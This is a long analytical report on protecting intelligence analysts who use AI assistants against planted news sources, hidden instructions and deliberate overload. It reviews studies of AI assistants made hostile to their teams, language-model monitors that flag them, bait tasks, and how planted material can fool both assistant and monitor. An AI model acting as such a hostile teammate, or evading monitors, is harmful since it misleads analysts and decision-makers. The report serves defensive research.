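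The advice to break a problem into small, well-defined questions, whose answers are easier to verify, could make an attack easier. When Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots, only narrow questions led to the Pravda network. An analyst who asks about one repair plant is therefore more likely to get the fake newspaper than one who asks what the brigade is doing. Asking both kinds of question and comparing the sources would reduce the risk.

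The comparison with a human source is also limited, because an assistant that retrieves documents is more like a courier who brings reports from strangers. Even if all the courier's past reports were accurate, the next stranger may be dishonest. Asking the assistant for a counterargument won't help much either if its search returned only planted pages. The record raises *c* against planted sources mainly through its fourth entry, and only if the analyst checks each document as well as the assistant.

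At five minutes per record, an analyst who asks 40 questions a day would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on paperwork. An attacker trying to overload the analyst could easily exploit this. In the earlier example of 50 referrals a day, adding three minutes per item would bring the workload to seven and a half of the analyst's eight hours. Four extra items a day would then start a backlog, instead of about 30. Having the software save prompts and outputs automatically, and asking for the other entries only where an answer supports a key judgement, would be safer. For three such answers a day, the entries would take 15 minutes.

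The paper also recommends rules for dropping an AI system, as a case officer drops a source who seems compromised. An agency needs such rules, but an attacker could trigger them by planting a few crude hidden instructions and making sure somebody finds them. The agency may then abandon an assistant that was usually right. A threshold based on measured errors would be harder to manipulate than one based on suspicion.

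### What to delegate and what to teach

Martin's distinction between collecting information and interpreting it can also be used to divide work between an analyst and her AI assistant. Writers in The Cipher Brief propose that AI collect, summarise and compare material, and that people interpret it. This keeps a person accountable for the conclusion. But planted pages enter through the assistant's search, and the analyst can interpret only what that search returns.

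How easily an analyst can check an AI's result may be a better guide to how much she should rely on it. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) distinguishes AI that speeds up tasks people could do themselves from AI that finds patterns they could not find alone. A colleague who speaks the language can check one translated call in ten, but nobody can check in the same way a claim that traffic patterns across 40 towns reveal a coming attack. Delegating the first kind of task frees time for checking, as long as somebody spot-checks the results. Findings of the second kind should carry less weight until other evidence supports them.

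Ellison mainly proposes AI literacy training, which would teach analysts to judge AI output but not to build the tools. They would learn to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case in front of them, and what its output represents. Ellison warns that people examine an output less carefully when it matches their expectations, and may then miss problems such as deliberate falsification. To help against planted sources, the training would also need to teach analysts to ask who could have put a document where the assistant would find it.

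Analysts train before an attack, so an attacker cannot use up the time set aside for training, but he can still leave them too busy to apply what they learned. It is less clear whether training raises the catch rate. Ellison's essay, which has not been peer-reviewed, makes an argument but reports no test. An article in The Cipher Brief cites research from 2025 in which high AI literacy gave no significant protection against automation bias. This is a reason to test a short course before relying on it.

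Michael Horowitz, who worked on the aircraft experiments, is more hopeful. He told Defense One (2026) that the West Point cadets' results suggest training could reduce automation bias. About twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about dangerous consequences of AI, but more of them also saw strong benefits in it (88%, compared with 73% of the public). That combination is sensible in someone who has to both use an assistant and doubt it. But much of the cadets' advantage came from recognising aircraft better. By analogy, a course on how armies repair and move their vehicles might help an analyst reject the fake newspaper as much as a course on language models would.

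*Bias Vs. Bots* proposes that officers practise under attack. Its fictional scenario, Operation Broken Signal, puts them in charge while an adversary disrupts and distorts their information. This is closer to a real attack than a classroom exercise in which all the evidence is true. An agency could also vary the workload to see which checks its analysts drop first.

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), argues that technology should be designed to fit the way experts decide, which under pressure often means recognising a situation they have met before. Some analysts told Dstl's researchers that working with AI felt like baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius.

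Recognizing a familiar pattern is fast, so overloaded analysts can probably keep doing it more easily than they can keep up a table of hypotheses. An experienced analyst may sense at once that this army would never send half a brigade to one repair plant. But a deceiver can imitate a familiar pattern. If the 9th Brigade trains near the border every October, its commanders could move it there in October for a real operation, and analysts may mistake the move for the usual exercise.

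Dstl also explains why firm evidence on all these methods is scarce. Its researchers found controlled experiments less helpful than they had hoped. The armed forces have few people free to take part, and analysts rarely learn what would have happened if someone had decided differently.

### What the minister should hear

If a planted report gets past the analyst, the minister has a last chance to question it. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how analysts should tell senior officials about the role of AI in an assessment. They held interviews and focus groups and ran a simulated crisis with senior officials. The work was commissioned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which helps produce the government's assessments.

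Officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were also more willing to believe it when other sources agreed. Looking for such agreement is a good defence if the sources are independent, but it fails if the army planted the newspaper article and made sure the human source's relative heard about soldiers on leave.

Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for the limitations of AI, with technical details available on request, and basic training for decision-makers. They also want a formal accreditation programme to check that AI systems are robust and secure. Without taking up analysts' time, such a programme could detect a model that obeys hidden instructions, but not a fake newspaper that appears after the test. An accuracy rate measured on ordinary documents might even give a minister false confidence, because an attacker's documents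 differ from those used in the test.

For the most serious decisions, the proposals include short, optional expert briefings just before the meeting. These take up analysts' or advisers' time when an attacker is most likely to be overloading them, and they are easy to skip in a crisis because they are optional. Even so, Hughes and colleagues warn that refusing to use AI could breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage, because people would miss patterns in material they had no time to read.

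If there is time for only one caveat, the result of the sensitivity check is probably more useful to the minister than an error rate. The analyst could write: "This judgement depends on one local news site that we have not been able to verify. Without its report, we would judge a move to the border more likely."

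## Detecting a hostile member of the team

An analyst who tells the minister about an unverified news site has examined her evidence, but not the assistant that supplied it or the colleague who reviewed it. Researchers have proposed two ways to detect whether either is working for an adversary. One uses a language model to monitor the team's behavior, and the other mixes test tasks with known answers into the team's work, like the golden questions used to spot tired reviewers. There seems to be no published trial of either method with working analysts.

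### A language model as observer

Musaffar and colleagues asked language models to judge, from the records of their 25 trivia teams, whether the AI assistant's behaviour was malicious. Each team's assistant had been honest for ten rounds and hostile for 15. For each round, the models received the players' chat messages, everyone's answers, the difficulty of the question and the points that each player gave to each team member, but not the question or the text of the answer options. The researchers warned the models that an honest assistant also makes mistakes and that people may distrust an AI too quickly.

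The models judged stretches of ten or five rounds. Half of the samples came from each phase, so guessing would score 50%.

| Rounds per sample | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | o3 | 82.0% |
| Ten | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% |
| Ten | GPT-4.1 mini | 69.4% |
| Ten | GPT-4o | 51.2% |
| Five | o3 | 82.4% |
| Five | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% |
| Five | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% |
| Five | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% |

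The study does not divide these errors into missed attacks and false alarms. Its 95% intervals are two or three points wide for most models, probably because it ran the same samples repeatedly. The ten-round test had 50 samples, so an accuracy of 82% is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

The weaker models mostly erred by classifying the assistant as helpful. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini did so on every five-round sample, and all the models did so on every single-round sample. Musaffar's team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 50 single-round samples from three teams. On the other 22 teams, the fine-tuned model flagged every hostile round as hostile, but also 17.8% of the harmless ones.

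To reduce false accusations, the researchers called the assistant malicious only after several flags. Three flags worked best, with an accuracy of about 78%, and this was also the fastest method. The assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 rounds in its hostile phase, so its third attack came after four or five rounds on average, whereas a ten-round sample takes up two thirds of that phase.

In daily use, three flags would be far too few to judge an assistant hostile. At a false alarm rate of 17.8%, an honest assistant gets three flags in about 17 answers on average, so an analyst who asks 40 questions a day would wrongly judge it hostile within half a day. Counting only the last ten answers would help, but if the errors are independent, an honest assistant still has a 26% chance of three or more flags in any ten answers.

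### A simpler rule the study left out

According to the study's abstract, simple rules cannot easily identify the hostile behaviour, but the only comparison reported is with random guessing. An obvious rule would be to count wrong answers. The honest assistant was wrong 25% of the time. If every attack was a wrong answer, the hostile one was wrong at least 69% of the time. If errors were independent and the rates were the same in every team, a rule that called an assistant hostile after at least five wrong answers in ten would be right about 93% of the time, and one that required at least three in five would be right about 86%. The teams surely differed, which would lower both figures, but the rule might well beat every model in the table.

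This method only works if somebody knows the right answers, and the study is inconsistent about whether the models had them. One passage and the printed instructions list the correct answer among the inputs, but another passage says the researchers withheld it. The models may have done worse than a tally if they had the answer. Without it, their 82% is more impressive, and their situation was closer to that of an analyst who won't learn for months where the 9th Brigade was.

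Without the answers, the models had to rely on how people behaved. If a player writes in the chat that the AI keeps getting things wrong, the observer mostly repeats a suspicion the team already has. The points that players gave the AI seem to have mattered less. Without the points or the difficulty of the questions, o3 did worse but the other three models improved.

All of this happened after the games, so no player received a warning. Musaffar and colleagues suggest using such an observer to prompt people to check more closely, but they do not guarantee that it would work against an attacker who prepares for it.

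### One hostile session in a thousand

Hostile sessions should be much rarer in an agency than in the trivia records, so most alarms would probably be false, as they are in security operations centres. Suppose that 1,000 analysts each spend a day with an assistant, that one of those sessions is hostile, and that a detector catches 90% of hostile sessions and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. On average, it would raise 0.9 real alarms that day and about 20 false ones (0.02 × 999).

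| Detector (invented figures) | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 2% false alarms | 0.90 | 20.0 | 4% |
| Catches 99%, 2% false alarms | 0.99 | 20.0 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, 0.2% false alarms | 0.90 | 2.0 | 31% |

Catching more attacks hardly raises the chance that an alarm is real, but cutting false alarms raises it a great deal. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits a detector's performance. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a model that calls every session harmless would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every attack.

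The false-alarm rate may be higher than 2%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms from detectors of prompt injection. One product, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the harmless results that software tools returned to an AI agent in a standard test. Those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the agent's tasks, because a single task involves several results. Another detector flagged none of the same results. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports that one detector of malicious add-ons for AI agents caught 95.6% of the malicious add-ons but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. An agency would have to measure the rate on its own analysts' sessions, because a detector with a low rate on other material could still have a high rate on those sessions.

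If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, 21 alarms take 42 hours, more than a full working day for five people. An investigator who clears four a day sees a real one about every six days. So many false alarms are likely to cause alert fatigue, yet the investigator must stay alert to an attack designed to look like normal service.

Sending the alarms straight to the analysts would save the investigators' time but could do more harm. In the earlier invented figures, confusing an analyst about a good assistant lowers the team's accuracy from 0.905 to 0.770. If every false alarm has that effect, 20 of them lose 2.7 sessions' worth of right answers. A real alarm can raise accuracy from 0.815 with a misled assistant to at most 1, which saves 0.17 sessions' worth after allowing for missed attacks. The false alarms would therefore lose 16 times as many right answers as the real ones save. That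 loss might be acceptable if the hostile session concerns the 9th Brigade and the other 20 concern grain exports, but the agency can't know this until someone has checked the sessions.

### Bait tasks and replacements

A test with a known answer gives firmer evidence than a general impression of someone's behaviour. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds such tests into a simulated surveillance team of unmanned ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst. The vehicles photograph possible targets, the AI agent classifies the pictures, and the analyst helps when the AI is too uncertain. A command centre, assumed to be secure, assigns the work.

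The team coordinates through a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and of one another. Each member keeps a record of the mission (maps, targets, results so far) and of its teammates (roles, locations, condition, how far to trust them). The command centre merges these records. If one vehicle reports a suspicious truck, others can then approach it from different angles.

Trust depends on agreement. With the simulation's settings, a member's trust after *N* tasks, of which *M* matched the consensus, is

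T = (M + 10) / (N + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

where *t* is elapsed time, which goes up by one with each task. Below 0.3, the member gets a bait task, which looks like ordinary work but has an answer that only the command centre knows:

- A vehicle has to photograph an object that the organisers placed there.
- The AI agent receives a simulated false detection, and the analyst cross-checks its answer.
- The analyst classifies an image that others have already verified.

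A member that passes the check is fully trusted again. If a vehicle fails the check, the command centre reinstalls its software remotely, which takes two mission periods. A failed AI agent goes through a code inspection and retraining on trusted data, which takes three periods. Replacing a failed analyst with a standby colleague takes five. Spare vehicles, AI agents and people fill in during these periods.

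Under the formula, a new member who disagrees with everyone gets a bait task after 23 tasks, and one who always agrees gets one after about 1,200. That is slow, though Wan and colleagues also describe periodic tests for analysts. Disagreement lowers trust in everyone involved, so an analyst who correctly rejects a compromised AI's answer loses trust, as the AI does. She may then receive less information, because the chance that teammates share an item with her equals her trust score. The bait task gives her a way to show that she isn't hostile.

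Wan and colleagues compared four schemes, running 100 simulations of each. The table shows approximate results at a moderate attack rate (0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1) when the members were at their most vulnerable.

| Scheme | Missions that succeeded | Analyst compromised |
|---|---|---|
| DASH: shared model, bait tasks and repairs | over 80% | under 2% |
| Shared model and repairs, no bait tasks | 60% | 30% |
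| Repairs only | 20% | 65% |
| Baseline, with none of these | 10% | 90% |

The abstract's claim of about 80% success under high attack rates, eight times the baseline, matches this table best. At the highest attack rate, with less vulnerable members, the results section reports about 70% success and the conclusion about 60%, compared with less than 10% for the baseline. DASH does much better than the baseline on any of these figures, but the eightfold claim is the most favorable to it.

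Bait tasks also account for only about 20 points of the 70-point gap between DASH and the baseline. The largest step, about 40 points, comes with the shared model. That step also lets the AI ask the analyst for help, which the two weaker schemes don't allow, so some of the benefit attributed to the shared model may come from ordinary human review.

No people took part in the study. In the main runs, the simulation assumes that an attack on an analyst succeeds 5% of the time, compared with 10% for an AI agent and 30% for a vehicle, on the grounds that security training protects people. In the table's harsher test, the analyst's figure is 20%. The simulated analyst doesn't tire or resent being tested, and a trained replacement is always available. The images are also very different from those used in intelligence work. They come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with no category for people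 or trees, although both are among the five kinds of object the team is meant to recognise.

Replacing an analyst after one wrong answer would be hard to defend in a real agency. If an honest analyst misreads 2% of verified images and is tested with one each week, she has a 65% chance of failing at least once in a year. Because hostile analysts are rare, most of the people removed would be honest analysts who had misread an image. Several failures on the same subject would be a better reason to talk to an analyst.

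### When the observer makes the same mistakes

A second observer could check the first one's alarms. In the example with 1,000 sessions, suppose the second observer has the same rates as the first, and an alarm counts only if both raise it. How much this helps depends on whether the two observers make the same mistakes.

| Correlation of errors | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
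|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 16% |
| 0.77 | 0.88 | 15.5 | 5% |

The last figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The table is only an illustration, because forecasting is a different task from detection, but if the correlation in detection is similarly high, the second observer adds almost nothing.

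Buying the observer from a different vendor may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which favours mixing vendors, but it also found that more accurate models share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, which is closer to an observer's job, and found about as much correlation between vendors as within one. Using a different vendor is still a cheap precaution, but the agency should measure how much the models' errors overlap before it treats two alarms as independent evidence.

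Planted material is even harder to detect, because it can mislead both models at once. Suppose that in 60% of attacks, the material that misleads the assistant also stops the observer from raising an alarm. The detector then catches 36% of hostile sessions instead of 90%, while the 20 false alarms remain, so only one alarm in 57 is real. An analyst who assumes a session is safe because the observer raised no alarm may also check less, which lowers the catch rate *c*.

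The fake local newspaper might not trigger an alarm, because an assistant that accurately repeats its story about the repair plant isn't behaving maliciously. Opening the link wouldn't help the observer any more than it helps the analyst. In DASH, an AI agent and an analyst who both accepted the story would gain trust because they agree. Keeping source documents away from the observer, as in the trivia study, removes one route for hidden instructions, but it also prevents the observer from questioning the article.

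Bait questions could help here if the agency based them on evidence that never appears online. Suppose a satellite photograph shows another of the army's brigades in its garrison, and the agency asks the assistant where that brigade is. If the assistant cites a local paper that puts it at a repair plant, the agency has found a planted or at least unreliable source, even though neither the assistant nor the observer has malfunctioned. The analyst still wouldn't know where the 9th Brigade is, but would have a good reason to distrust the paper's story about it.

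## Test environments for analysts working with AI

An agency can't know whether bait questions or an observer model would protect its analysts until it tests them on analysts. Real intelligence work is a poor setting for these tests because much of the material is classified, so outside researchers can't see or publish it. Planting false reports in live work to see who notices would also be unsafe, since a minister might act on one.

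The truth also emerges too slowly. An analyst who asks 40 questions a day gets about four wrong answers from an assistant with an accuracy *a* of 0.90. If the truth eventually comes out for one question in 20, researchers could score about one of those errors every five working days. Researchers therefore invent cases to which they know the answer. Because agencies have few analysts to spare for experiments, the participants are often volunteers.

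### An invented terrorist plot

A group at Arizona State University built one of the first such environments, the Reporting Assistant for Defense and Intelligence Tasks (READIT). *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how its design changed. In the first design, users would monitor social media for threats connected with a new US consulate in London. Forty-three online participants watched a walk-through of this version and rated it. But pilot participants and project advisers doubted it would be credible enough to test with real analysts, and the group had no suitable set of posts.

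The researchers switched to documents from the 2011 VAST Challenge, a contest in analysing data with visual tools. These describe an invented terrorism case, so researchers can share them freely and check a report against a known solution.

The group built two versions of READIT from a nine-criterion scorecard that others had derived from the tradecraft standards in Directive 203. One version showed where its material came from, how uncertain it was and when an alternative summary might be needed. The other gave little more than search results and summaries. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) had 177 experts evaluate either READIT or a system that compares faces with identity photographs. The experts generally gave the more open versions higher scores, and those scores correlated closely with their trust. However, Salehi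 and colleagues warn that a higher score may not mean that people and the system perform better together.

### MASTOPIA

An older language model wrote READIT's summaries, and the researchers improved them by hand. The group's newer testbed, MASTOPIA, is much closer to the assistants that analysts now use. It combines OpenAI's GPT models with retrieval from a VAST Challenge document set, according to *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems* from ARLIS, the University of Maryland's research laboratory for intelligence and security. ARLIS is funding a study in which the Arizona group adapts MASTOPIA.

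*Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 110 members of the general public played an analyst who has to write a report on a terrorist threat. The evidence was scattered through hundreds of news documents, and an AI assistant helped to find and summarise it. The study used two versions of the assistant, one high and one low in "responsivity".

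Responsivity is a machine's ability to go beyond its basic function and support what people need and expect, for example by planning ahead or adapting to them. The researchers measure it with a questionnaire of 23 items in six groups. One item covers whether the machine detects when a person has missed relevant information. An assistant that does this could point out a satellite photograph the analyst had overlooked, but it could also remind her of the fake newspaper's story about the repair plant.

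The study also records what people do and how they communicate with the assistant, and measures how quickly and how well the pair completes the task. The hypothesis is that people will trust a more responsive assistant more, and that this trust will improve performance.

Lee and colleagues have so far reported only pilot results. People rated the more responsive version higher on responsivity, and their ratings of it varied less. The questions were easier to interpret when the researchers adapted them to the task. There was evidence that people copied and pasted responses. If they were pasting the assistant's answers into their reports, a planted claim could reach a report unreviewed. There seem to be no fuller published results on trust or performance.

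The hypothesis needs testing under attack, because greater trust can look harmless until someone plants false material. As an invented example, suppose a more responsive assistant makes the analyst accept its answers more readily, which halves both her wrongful override rate *u* and her catch rate *c*.

| Analyst's trust | *u* | *c* | Team accuracy, clean sources (*a* = 0.90) | Team accuracy, planted sources (*a* = 0.70) |
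|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Higher | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.903 | 0.758 |

The extra trust lowers accuracy by almost six points with planted sources, but makes almost no difference with clean ones. Because the analyst probably also works faster, the responsive assistant would look like the better purchase if the sources were clean.

MASTOPIA seems well suited to testing attacks on analysts' decisions, because researchers could add one false article to the documents and know exactly which answer it should change. They would first have to make sure that the model hadn't learned the fictional case in training, since the 2011 documents have been public for years. Asking the model the questions without the documents would be a quick check, and changing the names and places would help keep it from recalling the case.

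A single report also yields little data. If the 110 participants were split evenly into two groups and each either got the culprit right or wrong, the groups' success rates would have to be as far apart as 50% and 75% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking many smaller questions about the same documents would provide more data.

### Passing work to the next shift

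In MASTOPIA, one person works with the assistant from start to finish, but in an agency, an analyst may read a report in the morning and go home before a colleague uses it at night. In July 2020, Susannah Paletz of the University of Maryland began a three-year, $616,700 grant from the US Army Research Office to study these handovers.

University of Maryland College of Information's *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks* describes a planned set-up for testing whether a chatbot makes two familiar problems better or worse. People overlook information that could matter, and they fail to notice errors, which the paper calls "inaccuracy blindness". Participants would get a mission description and source documents, search the documents and keep electronic notebooks, while a chatbot offered advice. Video and surveys would record how they worked. A second analyst can take over from what the first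 has left behind, so the two need never meet.

Paletz told Maryland Today, in *Army Research Office Grant to Fund Study to Improve Intelligence Analysis*, that she wanted a task "simple enough to be used by research participants with minimal training". Such a task solves the shortage of analysts to take part in studies, but leaves out much of what an experienced analyst might use to spot a false report. The project page describes the questions and methods but gives no findings.

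Handovers can help an attacker by hiding where a planted claim came from. If the day analyst writes "vehicles at repair plant" in her notes, the night analyst sees a colleague's finding instead of a story from an unknown website. Suppose each analyst would catch the false claim 20% of the time if she checked it herself. Two independent checks would catch it 36% of the time, but if the night analyst trusts the notes, the rate stays at 20%. A chatbot that has read both the notes and the article might make matters worse by presenting them as two sources that agree.

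### What official research programmes ask for

Australia's Office of National Intelligence (ONI) does not include attacks on human-AI teams among its 18 postdoctoral topics for 2026. Three topics in ONI's *National Intelligence Postdoctoral Grant* come near the subject:

- A topic on cybercrime asks why some people fall for scams repeatedly while others resist, and suggests large randomised trials of pop-up warnings and other prompts. An agency could test warnings about unfamiliar news sites in the same way.
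- A topic on misinformation asks why false claims about people or groups go on influencing judgement after a correction. If the same happens with military reporting, an analyst who learns that the newspaper is fake may still give its story some weight.
- A topic on reports of suspicious activity suggests language models to sort and assess them. The description doesn't mention that somebody could send in false reports to flood or mislead such a system.

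The list covers unclassified postdoctoral work only, so the office may be studying the question elsewhere.

US programmes have focused on the AI rather than the analyst. The IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowship Program offered a topic on AI systems that adversaries can fool, with a deadline in February 2023. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* publishes a question from an Air Force intelligence staff about how to verify that a language model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources. A summary of the fake newspaper could pass a traceability check. At Arizona State University, CAOE's *Enhancing AI for Homeland Security* describes a project that applies the READIT scorecard to ChatGPT's summaries, key details and timelines.

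The National Academies have proposed a research agenda on analysts who work with machines, ranging from human abilities to the design of whole systems. Attack research needs the same breadth. Fan and colleagues argue that an attack on an AI system is hard to assess without considering the person who decides what to do with the system's answer.

### A test of planted articles and overload

A good first trial would measure whether misleading the assistant and overloading the analyst together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. In the invented figures used earlier, that extra loss was 0.06.

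Researchers could probably adapt an existing testbed. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) planned to build a new one for human-AI teams, but several people they consulted advised them to look at existing ones. They found five candidates.

Each analyst works with an AI assistant in two four-hour sessions on different invented cases. Each session includes 40 questions with known answers. In one session, the analyst gets only those questions and has six minutes for each. In the other, she also gets 80 unimportant referrals, which leaves two minutes per item. Half of the analysts do the busy session first.

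A random half of the analysts work with clean documents in both sessions. The other half get the same questions, but their document sets contain planted articles. Before anyone takes part, the researchers run the questions through the assistant and adjust the material until the assistant gets 36 of the 40 right with the clean sets and 28 with the sets that contain planted articles. This fixes the assistant's accuracy, *a*, at 0.90 and 0.70 respectively.

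All the analysts are told before the test that some documents may be false, but not whether theirs are. The warning is fair to them, but it probably makes them more careful than usual, so they may catch a larger share of the false documents than they would in their ordinary work.

**Outcome measures.** The main outcome is the team's accuracy on the 40 questions, in line with Hood's argument for testing person and machine together. Analysts must answer every question by the end of the session, with a guess if necessary. The researchers also record:

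- *u* and *c*, with separate catch rates for planted errors and the assistant's ordinary ones;
- the time taken for each answer;
- which links the analyst opened and which searches she ran herself;
- how likely she thought each answer was to be right.

**Sample size.** The sample must be large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the extra loss of 0.06 at the 5% significance level. This requires the extra loss to be about 2.8 times its standard error.

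The calculation starts from how much busy sessions lower each analyst's score, then compares the average drop in the two groups. These drops will vary. With 40 questions per session, chance alone gives them a standard deviation of about 0.083. If analysts also differ in how badly overload affects them, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total *s* is about 0.097. The number of analysts in each group is then

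n = 2 × 2.8² × s² / 0.06² ≈ 41

The trial needs 82 analysts, or about 97 if 15% drop out. Other arrangements would need very different numbers.

| Arrangement | Analysts needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each analyst works in one condition | 224 | Few agencies could spare so many |
| Each works at both workloads, with clean or planted documents | 82 | Those who notice a planted article may be warier in the second session |
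| Each works in all four conditions | 36 | Suspicion carries over into the sessions with clean documents |

The first row assumes that scores within a condition have a standard deviation of 0.08. The designs in the other two rows need fewer people because they compare each analyst with herself, which removes differences in general skill. With the last design, an analyst who has just caught a fake newspaper will probably be suspicious of a genuine one in the next session, and the trial would then understate the damage from planting.

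Even 82 analysts is more than the 50 working analysts in the British trial of competing hypotheses, so several agencies might have to take part. If the real extra loss is only 0.03, detecting it would take about 328 analysts. A trial with 82 would also have only about a 60% chance of detecting a 0.03 loss from overload alone, because only the 41 analysts with clean documents provide evidence on that.

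A first run with students would expose badly written questions and replace the guessed standard deviations with measured ones. The trial with analysts would still be necessary, because the students' catch rate could be higher or lower than the analysts'.

**Recovery.** The trivia experiment ended while its assistant was still hostile, so it couldn't show whether people would trust a repaired one. After the second session of this trial, the researchers remove any planted articles, tell the analysts which answers those articles changed, and give everyone 20 more questions on clean documents. If the analysts who saw planted articles reject more of the assistant's right answers than the others do, the attack is still doing damage after the agency has found and removed the articles.
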